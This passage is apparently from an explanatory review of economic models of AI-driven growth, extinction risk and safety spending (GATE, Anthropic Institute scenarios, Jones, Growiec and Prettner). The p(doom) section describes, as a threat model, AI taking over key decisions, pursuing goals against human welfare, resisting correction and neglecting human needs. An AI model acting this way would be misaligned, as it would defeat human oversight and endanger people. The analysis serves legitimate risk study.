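Experts disagree about whether the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for AI that improves chip technology and 80 percent for AI that helps produce more chips. The article draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who also co-wrote the 2026 network paper, so it does not independently support that paper.

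Even odds of acceleration from software alone seem reasonable, since quite small corrections would push returns of 1.25 below one. Including chip research strengthens the case, because lowering software returns to 0.95 then raises the threshold for all the loops together only from 13 to 14 percent of tasks. But chips improve more slowly than software, and a new chip factory takes about two years to build. The software loop could therefore run fastest, but it is also the most likely to fail.

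### Why infinite output breaks the planner

No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equations must stop applying at some point. Davidson's 2021 report lists this among the objections to models of explosive growth. This objection is a good reason to distrust the final years before the explosion in such a model, but a weaker reason to distrust the earlier acceleration, unless physical limits take effect early, as GATE's software ceiling does.

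Infinite output is also a mathematical problem for a model with a planner, who ranks plans by adding up welfare over all future years. If welfare rises with consumption without limit, every plan that leads to an explosion has an infinite total, and the planner cannot choose between them. This would happen in GATE with relative risk aversion at 1, the lowest value the model allows. At the default of 1.45, welfare has an upper limit, so the planner can still rank the plans. A hundredfold rise in consumption brings 87 percent of the welfare gain that infinite consumption would bring.

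Finding the best plan would remain difficult. GATE's program moves forward one year at a time, and each step adds only a finite amount. In the software example, yearly steps make software about 700,000 times as efficient in year 18, when the exact solution is already infinite. Shorter steps would give a much larger number, so the result would depend heavily on the step length. A small change in early investment would also shift the date of the explosion and so cause huge changes in output just before it.

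Changes in saving would not prevent explosive growth. People who expect to be rich soon have a reason to save less, which would slow growth, but the return on investment also rises, which encourages them to save more. Trammell and Korinek show that if machine productivity keeps growing at a constant rate, people still save enough for consumption to grow faster than exponentially, unless their willingness to postpone consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer.

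Epoch AI avoided the problem by holding general productivity constant. The *GATE* paper explains that AI-driven research in the wider economy would produce explosive growth under many settings, and that the model would then probably need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials. Davidson's takeoff model has no planner, so a computer can follow its investment rules step by step until AI can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson and colleagues work out the condition for an explosion directly, so they do not need to describe the economy afterwards.

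A fixed resource such as land can also keep output finite. In Trammell and Korinek's version, machines do all the work but land still earns a constant share of income, and growth settles at

growth of output = growth of productivity / land's share of income

With a land share of 5 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year supports output growth of 20 percent a year. If productivity grew by 1.5 percent, output growth would reach 30 percent, the usual definition of explosive growth. Without automation, when capital earns about a third of income, productivity growth of 1 percent supports output growth of only 1.5 percent.

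## Scenario models that take AI progress as given

In a scenario model, the user sets how many tasks AI will be able to do each year, how widely people will use it and how much it will save, and the model calculates output, wages and employment. Higher output doesn't lead to better AI, so the model can't produce the runaway growth possible in models of automated research. Korinek argues for this approach in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* because the course of AI is so uncertain.

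In a model that takes AI progress as given, every assumption is a number that readers can see and change. The model also doesn't need a planner who looks decades ahead, which leaves room for details such as job searches and layoffs. But it can't show whether the economy could afford the AI that the scenario assumes, or how much faster AI would improve in a richer economy.

### One formula and a tenfold disagreement

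The simplest scenario model is a single multiplication. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, bases it on Hulten's theorem, which says that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of spending. If a task accounts for 5 percent of all costs and AI makes it 27 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 1.35 percent. For the whole economy, the formula is

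productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of income

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula with inputs based on its authors' own reading of the evidence, and gets a result ten times as large. The first two columns of figures below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool where readers can try their own inputs.

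| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of income | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The share of tasks that AI can affect explains almost half of the difference on a logarithmic scale, and the share that is profitable to automate explains a third. None of the four disagreements is very large, but they all go in the same direction and the formula multiplies them.

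Aghion and Bunel use the formula to estimate that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They get 0.8 to 1.3 points by comparing AI with past technological revolutions. Neither method could produce explosive growth with inputs like these, because the formula counts only cost savings on today's tasks and leaves out new products and faster research. It also measures productivity, not output, which can rise further if firms invest more.

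### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds investment and a labour market to this kind of calculation and applies it to the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's economic prospects, and some of the inputs come from its own data. Conversations with its Claude models suggested that AI makes people about five times as productive on a task, but the scenarios start from less favourable gains of 35 to 57 percent, which are closer to the results of field trials.

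The user sets five main inputs:

- **Tasks affected.** This starts at 14 percent in mid-2026. It is the average share of working time that goes to tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, with assistance counted as half.
- **Diffusion.** This is how often people actually use AI on the affected tasks, and it starts at 10 percent. In a Census Bureau survey, 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but most of them used it for only a few tasks.
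- **Gain per task.** This is the rise in productivity when someone uses AI.
- **Automation share.** This is the fraction of AI's work that it does alone. In Anthropic's usage data, about half of the use on its chat website looks like automation, and about three quarters of the use through its interface for software developers.
- **New tasks.** Automation may create new work for people. An earlier study found about one new task for every two automated between 1987 and 2017.

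Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's labour tasks done with AI, which is 1.4 percent for mid-2026. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
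| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
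| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario's inputs are close to Acemoglu's, since a 35 percent productivity gain lowers costs by 26 percent, but the scenario reaches them by 2030 rather than over ten years. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30 percent of all labour tasks by 2030, and AI does nine tenths of that work alone. On average, AI takes over about 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly five times the postwar pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate.

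### Where the capital comes from

GDP rises much more than total factor productivity in these scenarios because automation replaces workers with machines and computers. Without the extra capital, GDP in the substantial scenario would rise by only about 3 percent, roughly as much as productivity. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns, and they do not model savers deciding whether to provide that capital.

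Without AI, the capital stock in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra 56 percent of capital in the extreme scenario is worth almost two years of output. Building that much between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would require extra investment of more than half of GDP every year. The substantial scenario requires about 14 percent of GDP a year and the modest one about 2 percent. AI companies' spending plans for 2026 also come to roughly 2 percent of US GDP, although the companies build some of their data centres abroad.

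Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is more generous than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They defend it by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing and that builders can add capacity within a year or two. But investment in their extreme scenario exceeds even the 24 percent of output that GATE's planner spends on AI in the first year.

The return on capital is also low for such fast growth, rising only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent in the extreme scenario. Under GATE's saving rule, a household whose consumption grew by 15 percent a year would want a return of about 27 percent. Korinek and colleagues say that adding the missing link between consumption growth and the return households want could raise the return substantially, and they plan to include it in a later version.

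The results in the extreme scenario depend on how much the supply of capital responds to its return. If the capital stock grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its earnings, GDP is 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9 percent lower. With unlimited capital at today's return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the average wage is 30 percent higher.

### Wages and unemployment

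The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. When firms lay off cognitive workers, most of the new jobs are in the other group, which includes electricians, cooks and drivers. Switching groups is hard even in normal times, when only about one in seven people who find a job does it, and it is harder in the substantial and extreme scenarios.

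In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and 17.9 percent of these workers are unemployed. Other workers earn 34 percent more, because AI makes the economy richer and their work relatively scarce. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, since workers get 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger. Nearly all of the gain therefore goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income.

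Whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower wages or through unemployment depends on how quickly their wages adjust, and economists don't agree on that speed. The scenarios assume that half of any gap closes within a year. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would fall by 42 percent, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24 percent. GDP is much less sensitive to the speed of adjustment, with gains between 29 and 37 percent.

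### What the public expects

In an August 2026 survey, Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. About a quarter said AI could already build and maintain a working software product. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

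Other questions covered how much people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find a job. The researchers converted the answers into inputs and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all the necessary questions. The median projected GDP gain by 2030 was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

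This is weak evidence that the public expects substantial change, because respondents were not asked about GDP and converting their answers involves a lot of judgment. The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks, which the researchers count as 71 percent of cognitive work. But cognitive workers' median answer about their own jobs was that AI would be able to do tasks filling 27 percent of their hours. Using that figure as the input would put the affected share of all tasks at 17 percent, below even the modest scenario. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because the model uses answers about time savings from today's AI as the gain in 2030.

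### Why AI research adds little

In the Anthropic Institute's model, research spending is a preset share of GDP, so AI increases it only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research spending are both about 32 percent higher by 2030. This raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. Most of the increase comes late, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI.

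More time would help only somewhat, because new ideas get harder to find. A permanent rise of this size in research spending would eventually increase the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but this would take decades.

The ideas make people more productive at their work but don't improve AI, whose abilities follow the path the user has set. To account for AI speeding up AI research, the user has to choose a steeper path. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their research effect a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the network model of explosive growth with Davidson. The two papers are consistent because the scenario model leaves out the feedback between AI, chips and software.

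### Tools and agents in RAND's simulations

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and firms can make more of them. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (human workers + ω × AI agents)]^0.65

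where ω, between 1 and 10, is the number of people whose work one agent can do. In Tool World the number of agents is zero, but AI makes researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive.

This model is partway between a scenario model and GATE. A fixed share of output, between 0.3 and 10 percent, goes to computing, which runs agents that produce more output. The model does not include a decision about whether this investment is worthwhile.

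Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Growth averages 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045, the Agent World economy is on average 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy, but a minority of extreme runs raises this average. At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6 percent, its economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's. In 2 percent of the runs, Tool World grows faster. Sytsma also estimates that giving up agents would be worthwhile if safety and other benefits outside the model were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP.

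The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing can run, but the range used for this input is hard to reconcile with the report's own reasoning. Sytsma uses the same estimate of the brain's speed as Epoch AI, by which a machine as fast as one H100 could do the work of about four people who each work 5.7 hours a day. Yet the simulations appear to require 100 such machines per agent at best and 100,000 at worst. In GATE, even the hardest tasks need only about 30. If the simulations do require so many machines per agent, Agent World's growth may be far too low. The assumption that agents can replace people in any task, with no bottlenecks, pushes growth up.

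Sytsma also finds that growth rises sharply once agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, and suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. Part of this rise comes from measuring agents as a share of all researchers. Raising that share from 10 to 50 percent takes about 0.9 extra agents per human researcher, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent takes 8, so the rise doesn't show that each agent becomes more valuable past some threshold.

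### Seventeen regions competing for capital

Seth Benzell, who criticised GATE for having only one typical household, had earlier helped build a model with many households. That model, described in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), a paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, divides the world into 17 regions. Each region has people of every age up to 100, in three skill groups, who work, save, raise children and retire. Firms choose between older production methods and new ones that use more capital and less labour.

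In the main scenario, labour's share of US income falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share rises from about 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060. US GDP in 2050 is 71 or 75 percent higher than in the baseline (the paper gives both figures), equivalent to about 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. World GDP in 2050 is almost the same as in the baseline.

Savings fall short because firms in rich countries want to invest more while people who expect to be richer save less. This raises interest rates, and at these rates the new methods aren't profitable where labour is cheap. China doesn't adopt the most advanced ones until 2046. Investors move their money out of regions that wait, so those regions grow more slowly than they would have without AI.

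In the United States, low-skilled people born in 2020 are 49 percent better off over their lives and high-skilled people 70 percent. If the new technology mainly benefits the highest earners, the GDP gain is about half as large, and all low-skilled people born before 2060 are worse off than in the baseline. Benzell and Ye haven't simulated a capital share of 90 percent or more, partly because some poorer countries would then lose so much investment that they couldn't pay for planned welfare benefits.

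### Which differences from GATE come from inputs

GATE and the Anthropic Institute's model project more similar growth than their headline results suggest when AI does similar amounts of work. When AI does 30 percent of tasks, growth can exceed 20 percent a year in GATE and reaches 15 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. GATE reaches that share of tasks about three years earlier because its planner invests so heavily from 2025, whereas the user sets the date in the Anthropic Institute's model.

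The elasticity of substitution between tasks explains little of the remaining difference, since it is 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute's model and about 0.61 in GATE. The productivity gain per task matters more. GATE has enough computing to make its easiest automated tasks almost free, while AI in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario only a little more than doubles productivity on the tasks it does. If we leave out unemployment, the Anthropic Institute's equations give a 2030 GDP 43 percent higher than without AI at the extreme scenario's gain per task, and 91 percent higher if AI did the same tasks at no cost.

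The average wage would also be almost 80 percent higher than without AI, compared with about 6 percent in the original calculation, and labour's share of income would be 56 percent instead of 45. When automated tasks cost nothing, people spend their money on the tasks that still need workers. For a given amount of automation, wages in this model are therefore higher with excellent AI than with mediocre AI.

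Other differences come from the models' structure, so changing the inputs can't remove them. The Anthropic Institute's model limits AI to cognitive work, so AI can never affect more than 62 percent of tasks, while GATE goes on to full automation. GATE has no unemployment. It also treats the world as one economy, so it can't show the competition for savings that holds back world growth in Benzell and Ye's model.

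These models leave out the feedback from output to AI. The omission matters less before 2030 than afterwards, because users can imitate the feedback by assuming faster AI progress. To know how much faster, they would need a model that includes the feedback.

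## Harm, extinction risk and policy in the models

The damage function in DICE, which converts warming into lost output, is

Ω = 0.00347 × T²

where T is warming in °C and Ω is the share of output that warming destroys. The world loses 1.4 percent of output at 2 °C and 3.1 percent at 3 °C. Each further tenth of a degree costs more than the one before, about 0.14 percent of output at 2 °C and 0.21 percent at 3 °C.

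The damage function can also be used to set a carbon price. By the IPCC's central estimate, a trillion tons of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45 °C. In a world that is 2 °C warmer and produces $200 trillion a year, the damage function implies that one extra ton destroys about $1.25 of output every year. If output grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent, the present value of these losses is roughly $60. A tax of $60 a ton would lead companies to make every emissions cut that costs less than the damage it prevents. DICE does this calculation with temperature and output changing over time.

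### AI models without a damage function

GATE has no term for harm from AI, and the spillover add-on that the *GATE* paper describes covers only benefits to others. The planner's investment of 24 percent of world output in the first year is therefore optimal only if AI can't hurt anyone.

The scenario models include some losses, such as unemployment and lower wages in the Anthropic Institute's model. But none of that model's five main inputs represents accidents, misuse or loss of control, and Sytsma's RAND model also leaves out safety.

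Adding a damage function like DICE's to GATE would probably change little. If AI destroyed 3 percent of output every year, an economy growing by 20 percent a year would make up the loss in about two months. Harm can outweigh growth that fast only if it ends the growth or lasts a very long time, so economists who include harm have mostly studied extinction.

### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

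Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

A year of life for an average American is worth about 6 years of consumption, because it is valued at around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. In these units, the loss from the risk is 0.06 and the gain from growth is 0.10, so society starts using AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

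How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. With log utility (relative risk aversion of 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If c is consumption relative to today, the value of a year of life is

6 + ln(c)

This reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times today's level. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

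With relative risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is

7 × c − 1

This reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. Society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction.

If the yearly risk were 2 percent, neither society would use AI at all. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the example illustrates how sensitive the decision is to the level of risk and is not advice about actual AI.

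In a second version, the whole risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. The table gives the largest one-time risk worth taking. The row for 1.45 applies Jones's formula to GATE's default value.

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
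| 1.45 | 11% | 19% | 35% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When risk aversion is 2, even infinite consumption would raise welfare only a sixth above today's level. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring half of that gain anyway.

Longer lives matter much more than extra consumption, which loses value as people get richer. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and those extra years keep their value. If society also gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent. That figure is unreliable because it depends on lower mortality bringing the effective discount rate close to zero, which makes the future almost infinitely valuable.

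Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Growiec and Prettner on p(doom)

The term "p(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that first circulated in 2025, divide it into four probabilities:

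- p₁, that AI able to do all valuable work better than people arrives
- p₂, that it takes over the most important decisions
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start
- p₄, that its goals are good at first but it resists correction when they later prove wrong

Together these give

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If each probability is 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. The paper describes several ways a takeover could go wrong. For example, AI might neglect something people need, such as fresh water, or stop working after people have come to depend on it. Growiec and Prettner also argue that growth can't explode without a takeover, because human decision-makers would slow the economy down. The planner therefore has to accept the risk of doom to get explosive growth.

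In the baseline, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent and relative risk aversion is 1.5. The planner then accepts a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would accept AI only if people survived for at least 196 years after the takeover.

These limits are far stricter than Jones's, mainly because of how the paper values life. Its utility function makes life worth nothing when consumption equals 1, and its results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000. If the unit is dollars a year, life is worth living at any consumption above one dollar a year, which makes a year of life today worth a very large amount of consumption. The last column below repeats the calculation with Jones's value of 6.

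| Relative risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk in the paper | Largest acceptable risk with a value of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid such AI unless it were almost completely safe. That conclusion depends on valuing a year of life about 70 times as highly as Jones does. With Jones's value, the decision depends on how large the risk is, and the expert estimates that Growiec and Prettner list range from less than 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent.

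They also let the yearly extinction risk rise with consumption, which is closer to a damage function. They say the planner in the baseline would never accept such a risk, but their equations allow a very small one, starting at about 1 in 23,000 a year. There are no data for estimating how fast the risk would rise.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. For comparison, the US gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

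In the baseline, extinction has a 1 percent chance of occurring after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If only the welfare of people alive today counts, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

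Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including extinction risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. With the other inputs at their baseline values, optimal spending falls to zero once the risk is below about 0.24 percent.

The risk level at which safety spending becomes worthwhile depends on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. Some spending would be worthwhile at far lower risks if a few cheap precautions removed much of the danger, but even a large risk wouldn't justify spending if nobody knew how to use the money to improve safety. The model assumes how effective safety spending is, and that assumption matters as much as the extinction risk itself.

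Growiec and Prettner find that even a planner with log utility would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent extinction risk. This sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds, because consumption in their example grows by 30 percent a year, so what remains would reach the original starting level after seven years. The figure is also the most the planner would give up for complete safety, whether or not spending could achieve it. It therefore doesn't establish their claim that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Jones's calculation is better evidence for that claim.

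### Weitzman's argument about catastrophic tails

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate models built around central estimates can miss the most important risks. The DICE model assumes 3 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, but nobody can rule out a much higher figure. If the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough as their severity increases (a "fat tail"), those outcomes can dominate the calculation.

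Suppose welfare is −1/c, where c is consumption, which corresponds to relative risk aversion of 2. Consumption falls to a tenth of its normal level with a probability of 1 percent, to a hundredth with a probability of 0.1 percent, to a thousandth with a probability of 0.01 percent, and so on. Welfare in these cases is −10, −100 and −1,000, so each case contributes −0.1 to expected welfare. There are infinitely many such cases, so the expected loss is infinite. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step, the cases would contribute only about −0.11 in total.

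Nordhaus replied that the infinite result requires both a fat tail and a loss that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Jones's models the loss has a limit, because extinction is the worst outcome and each life has a finite value, so Weitzman's infinite loss doesn't arise. It could arise in a model that allowed outcomes far worse than extinction.

His warning about central estimates does apply here. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. Expected welfare depends on the mean, so a planner who gives equal weight to estimates of 0.01 percent and 20 percent should plan for a risk of about 10 percent, even if no expert gives that estimate.

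The range of possible outcomes from AI also has an extreme good tail. With log utility, infinite consumption is infinitely valuable, so Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. This is Weitzman's problem in reverse, because an unlimited gain outweighs everything else. Relative risk aversion above 1 prevents this by capping welfare.

### What policies do in GATE

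Users of GATE can cap the size of training runs or tax hardware. If a law limited training runs to 10^27 actual operations, the largest run would equal 10^31 effective FLOP once software reached its ceiling of 10,000 times the 2025 level. The largest inference bonus would raise capability to 10^33.5, enough for AI to do about 55 percent of tasks. When computing became cheap enough to make those tasks abundant, output would be about three times what it was with 10 percent of tasks automated, or nearly six times once capital had adjusted. Growth would then fade, so the cap mainly limits how far output can rise. The cap's real effect could be larger, since some software gains depend on scale.

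A hardware tax makes each dollar buy less computing. Under GATE's adjustment-cost formula, a buyer who doubles the stock of chips in a year pays 27 times the frictionless price for the last unit. If a tax doubled every price, a buyer willing to pay no more than that would stop when the pre-tax price reached 13.5 times the frictionless price, and would add 69 percent to the stock instead of 100 percent. But a planner who also collects the tax has no reason to buy less, so the program must make the planner treat the revenue as lost.

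A research subsidy would offset the wedge that makes the planner undervalue research. Its effect is small because progress in GATE responds weakly to research spending. GATE has no separate category for safety research, so a subsidy can only make AI more capable.

GATE doesn't include any harm from AI, so it can estimate the costs of a restriction but not the benefits. The *GATE* paper lists taxes, subsidies and labour-market rules as possible extensions.

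Suppose, in Jones's second model, that the one-time risk is 4 percent, AI would bring 10 percent growth, and the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year during a pause. With relative risk aversion of 2, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.12 percentage points. With log utility, the minimum reduction is about 0.66 percentage points. A forum post that summarizes Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, also extends the work to pauses. An error in the post's original code produced plans that were only locally optimal. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal for some inputs.

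### Rivals, distribution and a price on risk

A cap in GATE applies to the whole world because the model has a single planner. A real government could impose a cap only on the companies it can regulate, and other companies might then move ahead. Whether the cap reduces risk depends on how those other companies respond, and modeling that would require several decision-makers who react to one another.

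People also differ in how much risk they should accept. With relative risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula puts the value of a year of life at 6 years of consumption for an average American but at 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much. The average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth, and the poorer person up to 4 percent. GATE has one typical household, so it can't represent this conflict, or the possibility that the people who bear the risk get little of the growth.

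To include extinction, GATE would also need a value for survival. In the current model, adding a constant to everyone's welfare doesn't change the planner's choices. If the model let AI kill people, that constant would determine how much risk the planner accepts, as the difference between Jones's results and Growiec and Prettner's shows.

Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans has an expected cost of $3.4 billion. If a training run carried that risk, $3.4 billion would be the right tax on it, counting only Americans alive today. Scientists can estimate how much warming each ton of carbon causes. To set a tax on training runs, economists would need a similar estimate of the risk each run adds, but expert guesses about the total risk from AI don't provide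 one.

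## Testing a model of growth that has never been observed

No economy has ever had machines that could do most of its work, so economists can't check GATE against a past case. Some doubts concern the model's numbers, such as the training compute that AI needs to do every task, which could be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. Users can try any value in that range. Others concern its equations. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of capability, and no setting changes that shape. *GATE* lists both kinds of uncertainty among its limitations and acknowledges that varying the numbers can't fully make up for faults in the structure.

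The shape of the line can greatly affect output. Suppose automation starts slowly, so that the share of tasks AI can do still rises from 10 to 100 percent over the same FLOP gap, but with the square of the distance covered. Halfway across, AI can do 55 percent of tasks on GATE's line and 32.5 percent on the curve. With abundant computing, mobile workers and fixed capital, output is then 3.1 times its starting level on the line and 1.6 times on the curve.

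### Sensitivity runs and random simulation

A sensitivity run changes one input and holds the others fixed to measure how far the result moves, which shows where better data would help most. A Monte Carlo simulation draws every input at random from an assumed range and repeats the calculation many times, which shows how widely the results spread. Davidson ran one on the takeoff model, and Sytsma ran one on RAND's model.

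That spread is hard to guess. GATE's website offers presets that set all the parameters to their 5th, 50th or 95th percentile values. If ten independent inputs mattered equally and had bell-shaped distributions, the chance of a result more extreme than the one with all ten at the 95th percentile would be about one in ten million.

Random simulation can't show whether the assumed ranges are right. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) describes a comparison of three plausible distributions for future warming. All three had the same mean and variance, but they implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid the warming.

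Randomly varying the coefficients also can't show whether an equation has the right form, such as whether climate damage should rise with the square or the cube of temperature. DICE uses the square, and its damage function reduces output by 3.1 percent at 3 °C and 12.5 percent at 6 °C. A cubic function with the same loss at 3 °C would reduce output by 25 percent at 6 °C.

GATE's uncertainty add-on has a similar limit. Every path the planner considers follows the true one up to some ceiling and then goes flat. If the planner gives equal weight to ceilings of 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent, the probability of full automation starts at 20 percent. It rises to 25 percent when AI passes the first ceiling, 33 percent at the second, 50 percent at the third, and 100 percent at the fourth. The planner learns nothing before the first ceiling, because all five paths are identical until then. Real observers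 have the same difficulty telling from early progress where it will stop, but they must also allow for progress that departs from GATE's path much earlier.

### The charge of false precision

Pindyck mainly objects to using DICE and similar models to set policy. *Climate Change Policy* (2013) had already called them "close to useless" for this. His best evidence is the disagreement over the social cost of carbon. Nordhaus put it at $11 a ton in 2011, while Nicholas Stern's 2007 review implied more than $200, mainly because Stern used a much lower discount rate. Economists have no agreed rate, so a modeler who favours strict or lax policy can choose one that supports it, and the model makes the choice look scientific.

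Pindyck compares this with the *Limits to Growth* simulations of the 1970s, which predicted economic decline as natural resources ran out. The simulations left out the way rising prices lead people to use less of a resource and look for substitutes. People trusted them partly because it took a computer to run them.

Defenders of climate models reply that every model simplifies, and that the climate and the economy interact in too many ways to work out the consequences without one. They add that experts who give an opinion without a model still rely on an unstated one, which is harder for others to inspect than a written model. Pindyck accepts this for teaching and organising ideas, but for policy he would ask experts directly about a few catastrophes. In his example, output fifty years from now has a 20 percent chance of being 10 percent lower, a 10 percent chance of being 30 percent lower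 and a 5 percent chance of being half as large. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of output. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the emission cuts required gives a rough carbon price. Jones's calculations of acceptable extinction risk similarly use a few stated inputs and do not simulate how AI develops.

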